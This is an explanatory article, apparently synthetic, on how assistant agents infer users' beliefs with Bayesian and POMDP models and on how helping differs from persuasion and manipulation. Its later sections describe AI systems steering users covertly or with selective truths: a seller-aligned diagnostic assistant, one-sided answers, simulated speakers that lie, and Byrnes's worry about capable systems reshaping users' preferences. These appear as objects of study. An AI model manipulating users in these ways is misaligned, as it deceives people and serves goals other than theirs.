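# How assistant agents model a user's beliefs, attention and understanding and steer them toward the user's goals

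## Background: the parts of the problem

An assistant agent is an AI system that helps a person, the user, reach a goal. It may be a chatbot, a household robot or a program that watches someone work in a spreadsheet. It can help by acting directly on the world, as when a robot fetches a plate, or by changing what the user believes, notices or understands, so that the user can do the rest. To help in the second way, the assistant has to estimate the user's state of mind, work out which part of it is keeping the user from the goal, and choose something to show or say that will change that part. Researchers in human–computer interaction, robotics, dialogue systems and tutoring have all worked on versions of this problem. Much of the mathematics they share comes from probability theory and the theory of making decisions over time.

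### A package that is not missing

A programmer runs a Python program and gets a "module not found" error, which means Python cannot find a package (a bundle of reusable code) that the program needs. The programmer concludes that the package is missing and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but in a different Python environment from the one the program is running in. One computer can hold several environments, each with its own packages. Reinstalling the package where it already is will not fix the error. This example comes from *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of requests based on false beliefs.

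Ruan and colleagues give each part of the case a symbol. The user sees an observation $o$ (the error message), forms a belief $b$ (the package is missing) and issues a request $g$ (reinstall it), while the true state of the machine is $s^*$. They use the term belief-reality mismatch for a conflict between $s^*$ and an assumption in $b$ that matters to the task. Here the error message accurately reports that a search failed, but the user takes it to mean that the package is missing.

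The programmer's cognitive state is what they believe, attend to, remember and understand at that moment. The only parts that matter here are their belief that the package is absent and their inattention to environments. The target state is the cognitive state the assistant tries to bring about. Here, the programmer would know that the package is installed in one environment and the program is running in another. The target state need not include how Python searches for packages, unless the programmer wants to learn that.

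An intervention is anything the assistant does to change the programmer's cognitive state. The assistant could name the active environment, ask which one the programmer meant to use, or display the two locations side by side. To choose among these, it needs a user model, which is an account of how this programmer forms beliefs from what is on the screen and acts on them.

### From a request to a probable belief

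The assistant cannot inspect a belief, but it can read what the programmer types. Bayes' rule turns the typed evidence into probabilities for the beliefs that might lie behind it:

$$P(b \mid g) = \frac{P(g \mid b)\,P(b)}{\sum_{b'} P(g \mid b')\,P(b')}$$

Suppose that before any request arrives, the assistant assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to the user thinking the package is missing and 0.5 to the user suspecting the environment. Suppose also that a user who thinks the package is missing asks for a reinstall with probability 0.9, and a user who suspects the environment does so with probability 0.1. When the user asks for a reinstall, the assistant multiplies each prior by the probability of that request under that belief, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the first belief and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the second. Dividing 0.45 by the total of 0.50 gives 0.9, the posterior probability that the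 user thinks the package is missing.

That 0.9 describes what the programmer believes. To find out whether the package is actually missing, the assistant has to check the machine.

The probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 for the request form a small user model, and the answer depends heavily on them. If a programmer reinstalls things out of habit, and would ask for a reinstall with probability 0.6 even while suspecting the environment, the same request moves the posterior only to 0.6. Further evidence is handled the same way, with the old posterior as the new prior. If the first programmer next looks up the package's exact name, which has probability 0.6 under the first belief and 0.2 under the second, the posterior rises from 0.9 to about 0.96.

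In practice goals are uncertain along with beliefs. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, apply Bayes' rule to a mental state $m$ that can contain both, and score each candidate by how probable it makes everything the user has done so far. Their assistant then weights its help by the result:

$$P(a^A \mid \text{history}) = \sum_m P(a^A \mid s, m)\,P(m \mid \text{history})$$

Here $a^A$ is the assistant's action and $s$ is the current situation. Because of the sum, the less likely hypothesis still affects the assistant's choice. In the package case, a reply that just states where the package is and which environment is active helps the programmer whichever belief they hold. Explaining why reinstalling is a mistake would not help a programmer who already suspected the environment.

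### The loop

One estimate and one reply may not be enough, so the assistant works in a loop. It observes the user, infers their cognitive state, compares it with the target, intervenes if the difference matters, and observes again. Suppose the assistant names the active environment and the programmer answers, "Fine, so reinstall it there." The programmer now knows about the second environment but still thinks that a reinstall is the only remedy. The assistant should use this reply to update its estimate and address the remaining belief in its next message.

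*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this loop for robots in simulated homes. A robot watches a person and the surroundings, keeps separate records of what is true and what the person believes, and at each step either acts or does nothing. In one scene, a man named David has a false belief about where an apple is. The robot should stay silent while the belief doesn't affect what he is doing. Once the belief stops him from finding the apple, the robot should fetch the apple from the refrigerator and hand it to him. The comparison step therefore picks out only the false beliefs that block what the person is doing.

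Current systems do this poorly. The researchers' system intervened correctly and on time in 36.63% of cases and completed 14.36% of tasks accurately. Vision-language models that they applied directly at every step scored below 12.05% and 3.80% on the same two measures.

### The user's mind as part of the hidden state

The standard mathematical form for such a loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes an agent that must keep choosing actions while it cannot fully see the situation. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, write it as a tuple

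$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{O}, \Omega, \gamma).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, and $\mathcal{R}$ gives the reward. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, $\mathcal{O}$ gives the probability of each observation in each state, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Since the agent cannot see the state, it carries a belief state, a probability for every state. Suppose it takes action $a$, which may move the world from state $s$ to state $s'$, and then receives observation $o$. It revises its old belief state into a new one:

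$$b_{\text{new}}(s') \propto \mathcal{O}(o \mid s') \sum_{s} b_{\text{old}}(s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$$

The sum gives the predicted state after the last action. Multiplying by the factor in front corrects this prediction using the new observation, as in Bayes' rule.

When the agent is an assistant, the hidden state has to include the user's mind. The package case, cut down to two facts about the machine and two beliefs, has four states:

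| | User thinks the package is missing | User suspects the environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Package is missing** | True belief; installing it works | False belief; the user searches environments in vain |
| **Package is present, wrong environment active** | False belief; reinstalling it fails | True belief; switching environments works |

The assistant can run a command to determine the row but not the column. The user model therefore supplies two parts of the POMDP: the probability that a user in each column asks for a reinstall, which is part of $\mathcal{O}$, and the probability that a given message moves the user from one column to the other, which is part of $\mathcal{T}$.

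Zhu and colleagues worked out a full example with a forgetful user, who must look at an object in one room of a small maze, remember it, and walk to the matching exit. At each step the user loses the memory with probability $\theta$, which differs between users. The assistant sees the maze perfectly, and its hidden state consists of $\theta$ and the user's current, possibly corrupted, memory. The assistant can do nothing without penalty, remind the user of something seen earlier for a small penalty, or suggest the next move for a larger one. A reminder restores the memory, and the user then decides. A suggested move doesn't change the memory, and the user follows it only when unsure enough.

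The assistant learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone ($\theta$ up to 0.3). It gave forgetful users more reminders and suggestions, and relied more on suggested moves when $\theta$ reached 0.9, since such a user would forget the reminder at once. The result shows that the formalism can distinguish helping someone remember from telling them what to do. The researchers simulated all of these users and programmed them to trust every reminder, so the result doesn't show whether people would respond this way.

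### From hidden goals to hidden beliefs

Microsoft's Lumière project supplied an influential early version of the approach. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998), in *The Lumière Project*, built a probabilistic user model for the Excel spreadsheet program. It separated a user's goals, the tasks at the focus of attention, from the user's needs, the information or automated actions that would make those tasks quicker or easier. Evidence included pauses, searches through several menus and commands that the user promptly undid. The prototype reasoned about some 40 problems and offered help unasked when the probability that the user needed it passed a threshold that the user could set. (Horvitz later developed a rule for when to act that weighs expected benefit against cost.)

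Before building the software, the team had human experts play its part. The experts watched Excel users from another room and typed advice to them, and the users thought it came from an experimental help system. The experts could often recognize users' goals, but usually with considerable uncertainty. When the advice was bad, users still took it seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts forgot that their own advice was now a cause of this behavior, so they took it as proof that they had guessed the goal correctly and pushed further in the wrong direction.

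Microsoft shipped a derivative in January 1997 as the Office Assistant. It covered far more goals, up to thousands in each application, but left out much of the user model. It kept no lasting profile of the user, did not reason about the user's competence and considered only the most recent events. It also did not use the estimated need for help to decide when to offer help, and it showed the results of its inference only when the user asked.

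In 2007 Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, put the problem into POMDP form, with the user's goal as the hidden state. In a longer paper under the same title, Fern and colleagues (2014) define a version in which the assistant sees everything except the goal $g$. After the user takes action $a$ in state $s$, the assistant updates

$$P(g \mid O_t) = \tfrac{1}{Z}\, P(g \mid O_{t-1})\, \pi(a \mid s, g),$$

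where $O_t$ is everything observed so far, $\pi$ is the user model and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It then scores each possible action by its value under each goal, weighted by that goal's probability. This shortcut treats all doubt about the goal as gone after one step, so it gives no credit for asking a question. Exact solutions are out of reach in general; the problem is as hard in the worst case as solving a general POMDP.

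The shortcut worked well in small worlds. Twelve graduate students walked through a grid of doors to fetch wood, food or gold while the assistant tried to open the right doors ahead of them. Two variants of the assistant cut the number of actions the students took by 55% and 51% on average. Opening doors at random would have cut it by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut it by 78%.

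This model assumes that the user acts on the true state of the world and that the assistant is unsure only of what the user wants. It therefore cannot represent the programmer's mistake in the package case. Because the package is present, the model must treat a request to reinstall it as either noise or a sign of some other goal, such as wanting a fresh copy. An assistant that infers such a goal will reinstall the package and count that as a success.

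Systems modeled the user's beliefs separately from their own before Lumière. In *A Model of Plan Inference* (1986), Pollack criticized dialogue systems that assumed users shared their beliefs about actions. In her example, a user wants to keep Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to make it readable by faculty only. There may be no such setting, or it may exist but not stop Tom, because he manages the system and file permissions don't apply to him. Each mistaken belief calls for a different answer. Pollack's model used logic without probabilities and assumed that the system's own beliefs were complete and correct.

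Later work combined the two lines of research. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020) describes a robot system that infers whether a person holds a false belief before it helps them. The main test was the Sally-Anne task, in which someone may not see an object being moved and so looks for it in the wrong place. On 200 questions about scenes filmed from several viewpoints, the system was right 81% of the time, compared with 39% for a baseline. In the cases of the forgetful maze user and the mistaken programmer, the assistant must likewise infer beliefs or memories as well as goals.

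Fern and colleagues also assumed that the user ignores the assistant. In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption. They divide an assistive interface into a passive task, which changes predictably when someone acts on it, and an active assistant, which makes its own choices. The user is also active. In each round the user observes and acts, then the assistant observes and acts, and each has an internal state that the other usually cannot see. In the package case, the task is the machine with its files and environments.

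Treating the user as a second agent matters because users adapt. A programmer who learns that the assistant always checks the environment may stop diagnosing errors and type "reinstall it" whatever the cause. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 would then no longer hold, and the assistant could infer much less about the programmer's beliefs from the same request. However, the full two-agent problem is often computationally intractable, so designers commonly use a fixed user model, which turns the problem back into a single-agent POMDP.

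## How this differs from doing the task and from persuasion

An assistant can get a programmer's code running while leaving the programmer as confused as before. It can also change the programmer's mind without helping them. We can distinguish both cases from the help described so far by writing down what each kind of assistant maximizes.

### Three objectives

Let $s$ be the state of the world and $c$ the user's cognitive state, and let $s'$ and $c'$ be those states afterward. $U(s')$ measures how well the outcome meets the user's goal, and $V$ measures how well things turn out for a persuader. The assistant can choose an action $a$ on the world or an intervention $m$ on the user. The user's next action $a^U$ depends on $c'$.

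$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Task completion:}\quad & \max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[U(s') \mid s, a\right] \\
\text{Persuasion:}\quad & \max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}\left[V(c', a^U) \mid c, m\right] \\
\text{Cognitive assistance:}\quad & \max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}\left[U(s') \mid s, c, m\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

In the last line, $s'$ is the state that the user's own action produces. A fuller version would subtract the user's effort in reading $m$ and acting on it. Task completion and cognitive assistance have the same payoff, so they differ only in who does the work. Like cognitive assistance, persuasion works by influencing the user's mind, but it serves the persuader's payoff.

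To see all three in the package case, suppose that the company behind the assistant also sells a hosted programming environment.

| | What the assistant does | What the programmer then believes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task completion** | Switches the program to the environment that holds the package | Perhaps still that the package was missing | The program runs |
| **Persuasion** | Describes, truthfully, how often people mix up environments on their own computers, and links to the hosted service | That managing environments alone is too much trouble | The programmer subscribes |
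| **Cognitive assistance** | Shows where the package is and which environment is active | That the program is running in the wrong environment | The programmer switches environments and the program runs |

The choice between task completion and cognitive assistance is mostly practical. If the program has to run once, before a meeting, the assistant should switch the environment. If the programmer installs packages every week, the same false belief will cause the same error again, so explaining it now will save time. The assistant can also do both by switching the environment and saying in one line what was wrong.

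Cognitive assistance is harder to tell apart from persuasion, because both can consist of the same true sentence.

### Steering a rational person with true evidence

An assistant that never says anything false can still steer a careful user away from the user's own interests. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed this with the example of a prosecutor (the sender) and a judge (the receiver), who both initially believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts only if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

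The prosecutor decides what to investigate: which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order. The law then requires him to report the full result. His best investigation has two possible results, $g$ (pointing to guilt) and $i$ (pointing to innocence), with these probabilities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi(g \mid \text{guilty}) &= 1, & \pi(i \mid \text{guilty}) &= 0, \\
\pi(g \mid \text{innocent}) &= \tfrac{3}{7}, & \pi(i \mid \text{innocent}) &= \tfrac{4}{7}.
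\end{aligned}
$$

When the judge sees $i$, she knows the defendant is innocent and acquits. When she sees $g$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid g) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5,$$

which is just enough to convict. (The model assumes that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favor.) Result $g$ comes up 60% of the time, so she convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. She also knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

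The prosecutor can do no better than this. A rational person's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average to their initial belief, which is 0.3 here. If every conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, the prosecutor can win convictions at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that a sender gains from persuasion if the receiver would not take the sender's preferred action by default and small changes in the receiver's initial belief would not change what the receiver does.

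This does not make the judge any more accurate. She convicts all the guilty (30% of defendants) and acquits four-sevenths of the innocent (another 40% of defendants), so she is right 70% of the time. If she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone, she would also have been right 70% of the time. A complete investigation would have made her right every time.

An assistant that diagnoses computer problems is in the prosecutor's position when it chooses which checks to run. Suppose that 30% of programmers who see the error have a badly broken setup, and that a programmer will pay for the hosted service if they think the chance of a broken setup is at least 50%. An assistant working for the seller could run a check that flags every broken setup and three in seven of the sound ones. Even if it described the check accurately and reported each result honestly, it would sell to 60% of the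 programmers, and half of those buyers would have sound setups. The seller also doesn't need a special device to commit itself to honesty. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable facts to disclose.

In the same model, full disclosure is best for a prosecutor who shares the judge's payoff, as an assistant working for the user shares the user's. If the judge assigns probability $\mu$ to guilt, her best verdict is right with probability $\max(\mu, 1-\mu)$. This function is V-shaped and therefore convex, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that full disclosure is best when the sender's payoff is convex in the receiver's belief. The result covers any sender who shares the receiver's payoff, because the best payoff a rational person can expect is always convex in that person's beliefs.

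Real users can't absorb everything, so even a well-meaning assistant has to leave things out. It differs from the prosecutor in the payoff it uses to decide what to leave out, and the user can't infer that payoff from any single message.

### What counts as manipulation

The prosecutor's conduct may strike some readers as manipulative, but a definition of manipulation that covers it is hard to find. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. He might exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Philosophers have proposed three main explanations of what such tactics have in common.

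Some hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this covers subliminal messages and hypnosis, if they work, but none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya can still deliberate about all of them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely, as hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily notice. This fits framing effects and misdirection but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. A still looser account, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. In more recent versions, a manipulator deliberately interferes with a person's ability to respond to reasons, though it is unclear which reasons should count.

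A second family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. In Noggle's version, beliefs, emotions and attention each have an ideal, and a manipulator tries to make them fall short of it. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if too much of it goes to something that matters little to the choice. This account suits assistants well because it covers attention as well as belief. Its defenders disagree about whether the result must actually be faulty or the manipulator must believe it is. An assistant that sincerely passes on a false diagnosis is a manipulator only if the result must actually be faulty. The account does not cover charm and peer pressure, since they need not trick anyone.

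Those tactics are natural examples of the view that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. The encyclopedia describes a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. Most supporters of this view claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Others call an influence manipulative if it uses either trickery or pressure. This combined account covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

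The prosecutor fits none of the three. He works entirely through the judge's reasoning, leaves her with exactly the belief that the evidence supports, and puts no pressure on her. But the encyclopedia allows that merely selecting which true information to present might be manipulative. It gives nutrition labels as a possible example, since they may lead shoppers to think about health rather than taste.

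Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, approach the question from the side of the machine and identify four marks:

- **Incentive.** Influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent.** One can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
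- **Harm.** The person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

A cognitive assistant has the first two marks by design. Carroll and colleagues describe an incentive as a path in a causal diagram that runs from the system's actions, through some feature of the world, to its reward. In the third objective above, that path runs through the user's mind, as it does for persuasion. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that orders math exercises to improve learning, which would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe. Some researchers have proposed classifying all intentional influence as manipulation, but they object that this would count such a tutor as manipulative.

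Covertness and harm are the remaining criteria for telling help from manipulation, and both are hard to define. People may not know how a system chooses its outputs, how a company trained it, or that it is running at all, and it isn't obvious which kind of ignorance matters. Harm depends on the baseline used for comparison. The judge is no worse off than she would have been with no investigation, but much worse off than with a complete one. Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing a baseline for realistic changes in belief or preference always involves a value judgment.

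Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior. The ban applies if the system appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and thereby causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the Act was still a draft, proposes interpreting "purposefully" in terms of incentive, intent and covertness, where intent distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident. It also warns that covertness is a useful but imperfect proxy for manipulation. Steering someone into an unnecessary subscription would probably not cause significant harm, so much everyday steering falls outside the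 ban.

### Four criteria and three hard cases

Four simpler tests recur in this literature: whose goal the assistant is pursuing, whether what it conveys is true, whether it is open about what it is doing, and whether the user endorses the change afterward. Their results match in easy cases but differ in harder ones.

An assistant can help covertly. Suppose it notices that the programmer keeps overlooking the name of the active environment, and it moves the name next to the error message without saying so. The move serves the programmer's own goal, the information is true, and the programmer would probably be glad of the change, but the assistant hasn't been open about it. Defenders of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to improve decisions) would add that the name has to go somewhere, but the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every deliberate use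 of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a crowded subway who can't avoid bumping into people, and who uses this to bump a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

A better defense of the moved label comes from Strudler's remark, quoted in the encyclopedia, that manipulation works only because the person doesn't know how it works. The label would work just as well if the assistant explained it. If an assistant gave the programmer a false deadline to make them concentrate, explaining it would ruin the effect. The same test raises doubts about false displays designed to produce true beliefs, and these displays also fail the test of true content.

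A true answer can still mislead if it is one-sided. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane and tells the friend about real recent crashes. In the package case, the programmer might ask whether the hosted service is worth having, and the assistant might list three genuine advantages and omit the price. The programmer's later approval is weak evidence that the answer was fair, since a programmer who never learns the price of the alternatives may stay satisfied for years.

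One-sidedness isn't always a fault, however. A programmer who has already decided to subscribe may ask for the strongest case against it, and a balanced answer wouldn't meet that request. A one-sided answer is appropriate when it serves the programmer's purpose and the programmer knows it is one-sided. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) covers both points when it defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the system hides from the user.

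In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers gave these answers to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" each person to drop the belief. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. The researchers told all participants that they were talking to an AI.

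In the results as first published, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of controls, and the discussion group's average belief had not risen again two months later. People who called the theory highly important to their worldview moved less, by 5.84 points.

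*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening criteria in the manuscript did not match those in the published analysis. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 first reported. The reduction was still about 20% and still lasted two months.

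Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a summary for journalists, reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims in the study true, 0.8% misleading and none false. These facts also seem to explain much of the effect. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, varied the conversations in eight ways, and the effect persisted in most of them. Another study by the ADL, an organization that campaigns against antisemitism, attributes the original effect mainly to the factual content of the replies.

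But this criterion depends on the assistant knowing the truth. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes the same kind of conversation about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, held within days of the attempt. So soon after an event, an honest assistant may say some things that turn out to be wrong.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI and could see that it was arguing against them. But *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the effect held even when people thought the AI was a human. Someone could therefore hide the AI without losing the effect, so openness will have to come from a rule or a designer's choice.

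When a belief stays lower for two months, the change has lasted, but we still don't know whether the person is glad of it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users whether they approve of a change once it has happened. Users' answers would be informative here, although a thoroughly brainwashed person would also approve.

Here the researchers clearly chose the target, and the participants had not asked anyone to examine their beliefs. By the objectives at the start of this section, this was persuasion, though it was honest and open. One could argue that the researchers served a goal the participants already had, since nobody wants to hold false beliefs. That argument needs care, because anyone who is sure of being right can make it. It is much stronger when the false belief blocks something the person is trying to do. A programmer who thinks the package is missing wants the program to run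 and will see within a minute whether the correction worked. A person with a theory about an assassination usually has no such task, and so no similar way to test the correction.

### Can an AI system have a concept of manipulation?

All of these criteria use everyday ideas such as a person's own goals and judgment. Byrnes's LessWrong post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that such ideas may be simple only within the way humans describe minds. Every decision has earlier causes, including biology, circumstances and what other people have said, but people ordinarily treat a person's will as a starting point with no causes. They then consider an action the person's own if it traces back to that will, and manipulated if it traces back to someone else's. The better an observer can predict someone, the less useful this everyday picture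 is to the observer.

This matters for assistants because they need accurate user models. Byrnes expects future systems far more capable than people to treat humans as one more thing that responds predictably to their actions. An instruction not to manipulate might then constrain such a system very little. He adds that people who become good at influencing others rarely call it manipulation and instead call it counsel or leadership. A capable system with a goal of its own could describe its influence the same way while gradually changing what its users want.

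Several replies defend the distinction. The most useful one for assistants separates plans from preferences. Plans rest on predictions, so honesty is enough when an assistant influences them. If it accurately describes how it expects each option to turn out, a user who then changes plans has lost nothing. But an assistant should get explicit consent before trying to change a user's preferences. The commenter who wrote this reply would probably agree to a change that made them enjoy salads more than burgers, but would want to be asked first. Another commenter in the same discussion says that an AI may tell someone that a store is closed, which changes a plan, but should not tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs to change how much they care about pigs.

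This rule works for the package case, because the conversation changes the programmer's plan but not the goal of getting the program to run. The rule needs strengthening for cases like the prosecutor's, since he is honest about everything he finds. Honesty would also have to cover which options the assistant describes and which facts it looks for. The pig example is difficult for another reason, which is that the stories may be true and a person deciding what to eat may want to hear them. Byrnes replied that he had no good idea how to build the distinction between plans and deeper values into the kind of AI he studies.

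Another reply is to ask whether the outcome depends on the person. A manipulator who wants everyone to choose pink ponies will tailor the arguments to each listener, but the outcome is predictable without knowing who the listener is. Honest counsel leads different people to different choices. By this test the conspiracy study looks like manipulation, since the model adapted its arguments to each participant but always argued for the same conclusion. But so does good math tutoring, because every student should reach the same answer. For matters of fact, a better test is whether the assistant would have argued for something else if the facts had been different. An assistant ordered to persuade fails this test, because the order fixes the conclusion before anyone looks at the facts.

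A related suggestion is that an AI should try to make people fully understand the evidence without trying to determine what they conclude from it. Byrnes had considered and rejected an assistant with no stake in what the user ends up believing, because he doubts that anyone can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands it. An assistant that wants people to understand the evidence avoids that objection, but it still has to decide what the evidence is.

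Others propose that the user tell the AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. Critics answer that a capable system with other aims could search for kinds of influence the user wouldn't recognize. One commenter prefers to ask whether a change of mind is legitimate, meaning that the person would trust the process in advance. For example, most people would defer to the opinion they will hold after studying a question, but not to the one they will hold when drunk. Trusting the process in advance avoids the problem with asking for approval afterward, but the commenter expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values.

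There is also an argument that a simple concept of non-manipulation exists and nobody has found it yet. A generally intelligent system solves a problem by splitting it into parts, and it could not function if the process working on one part kept taking over the other processes for its own ends. The processes in any such system must therefore have some way of not manipulating each other. Byrnes doubts that human minds consist of separate solvers in this way. He thinks people keep the larger goal in the background while they work on a piece of it.

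Byrnes's argument is strongest when a person's goals are still forming. A programmer with a broken program has a settled goal, and we can check whether an assistant's influence serves that goal without a theory of free will. If the same programmer asks whether to give up programming for management, the conversation may help create the preference that the programmer later uses to judge the advice.

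## Choosing the state to aim for

Before choosing a message, an assistant needs to decide what the user should believe, notice or understand afterward. In the earlier example of the programmer who wants to reinstall a package already installed in another Python environment, at least four such targets make sense, and each calls for a different message.

| Target state | Message in the package case | When it suits |
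|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs that match the assistant's own** | A full explanation of environments, how Python searches them and what this machine holds | The programmer faces many related decisions that the assistant can't foresee |
| **Beliefs just good enough for the present goal** | "Your program is running in the wrong environment." | The program has to run now |
| **Understanding that lasts without the assistant** | "Which environment is your program using, and which one has the package?" | The same error is likely to come back |
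| **A clearer goal** | "What are you trying to build?" | The programmer hasn't decided what the package is for |

### Accurate, sufficient and lasting beliefs

A user with an accurate picture of the machine can pursue goals that the assistant doesn't know about. But the full explanation takes time to read, and most of it is irrelevant to the error. It also passes on any mistakes the assistant has made about the machine, and a programmer who has come to share all of the assistant's beliefs is less likely to catch those mistakes.

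Good-enough beliefs ask much less of the user. Suppose that either switching environments or reinstalling will fix the error, but not both. Switching takes one minute, reinstalling takes four, and the programmer will try one remedy and then, if it fails, the other. If the programmer gives probability $p$ to the environment being the problem, the expected times in minutes are

$$\text{switch first: } 1 + 4(1-p), \qquad \text{reinstall first: } 4 + p.$$

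Switching first is faster whenever $p$ is above 0.2, so a programmer who starts at 0.1 needs only a hint that the environment might be the cause. If switching took four minutes and reinstalling took one, the threshold would be 0.8, and the assistant would have to show some evidence. The target is a range of beliefs, and its limits depend on how bad each mistake would be for the user.

Some false beliefs also fall within the range. Telling the programmer "The copy in this environment is corrupted, so use the other one" would get them to switch, but it would also leave them with a false belief they could act on next week. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) demonstrates this problem with simulated speakers, who each tell a listener something before the listener picks one of three options. A speaker that optimized only for accurate beliefs chose a true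 statement at random, whether or not it helped with the choice. A speaker that optimized only for getting the best option chosen said something false more than half the time, and its listeners did poorly on other choices, with an average reward of 0.486.

A speaker that combined the two aims also lied often, but it distorted beliefs less, and its listeners averaged 0.522 on other choices. Both of these speakers became more truthful when they had to prepare the listener for a larger set of options, since a falsehood that helps with one decision is less likely to help with many.

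In a later paper, Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, again give a speaker both concerns. An assistant could score a message $m$ in the same spirit:

$$\text{score}(m) = \lambda \cdot \text{accuracy of the user's beliefs} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{value of the user's next action}$$

The simulations suggest that a weighted score alone won't keep an assistant honest. It would be safer to rule out false messages first and use $\lambda$ only to set how much extra true information to include.

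Lasting understanding usually takes more time at first. Suppose that working through the assistant's question takes the programmer ten minutes longer than reading the answer, that the programmer has a 0.6 probability of remembering the lesson, and that each repeat of the error would otherwise waste five minutes. The lesson then saves an average of three minutes per repeat, so the programmer recovers the extra ten minutes by the fourth repeat. A programmer who is borrowing someone else's computer for an afternoon would never recover them.

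Asking why the programmer wants the package could make all of this unnecessary. If they only want it to draw one chart for a report, a spreadsheet might do, but if they know exactly what they are building, the question will irritate them. Unlike the others, this target concerns what the user wants, which the assistant can't check by running a command.

### Where the goal comes from

An assistant can learn a goal from what the user says, from what the user does, or from a judgment about what the user would endorse on reflection. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of systems for co-creation between people and AI, lists several versions of the first two. A user may describe the desired result, answer questions that the system uses to piece together the goal, or provide existing work from which the system infers it. The user's edits to the system's output can also serve as the next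 request.

A stated goal can rest on a false belief, as in the package case, or go out of date. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests long-term personalization and includes preferences that change after events in a user's life. Each question has one right answer and four wrong ones, and when a preference has changed, one of the wrong answers fits the old preference. A model that made errors at random would choose that answer in 25% of its errors, so a higher share indicates that the model is serving a goal the user no longer holds.

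Asking again helps, but the question can affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence on this. In one classic experiment, people favored a medical treatment more when researchers described its results as chances of survival rather than death, although the probabilities were identical.

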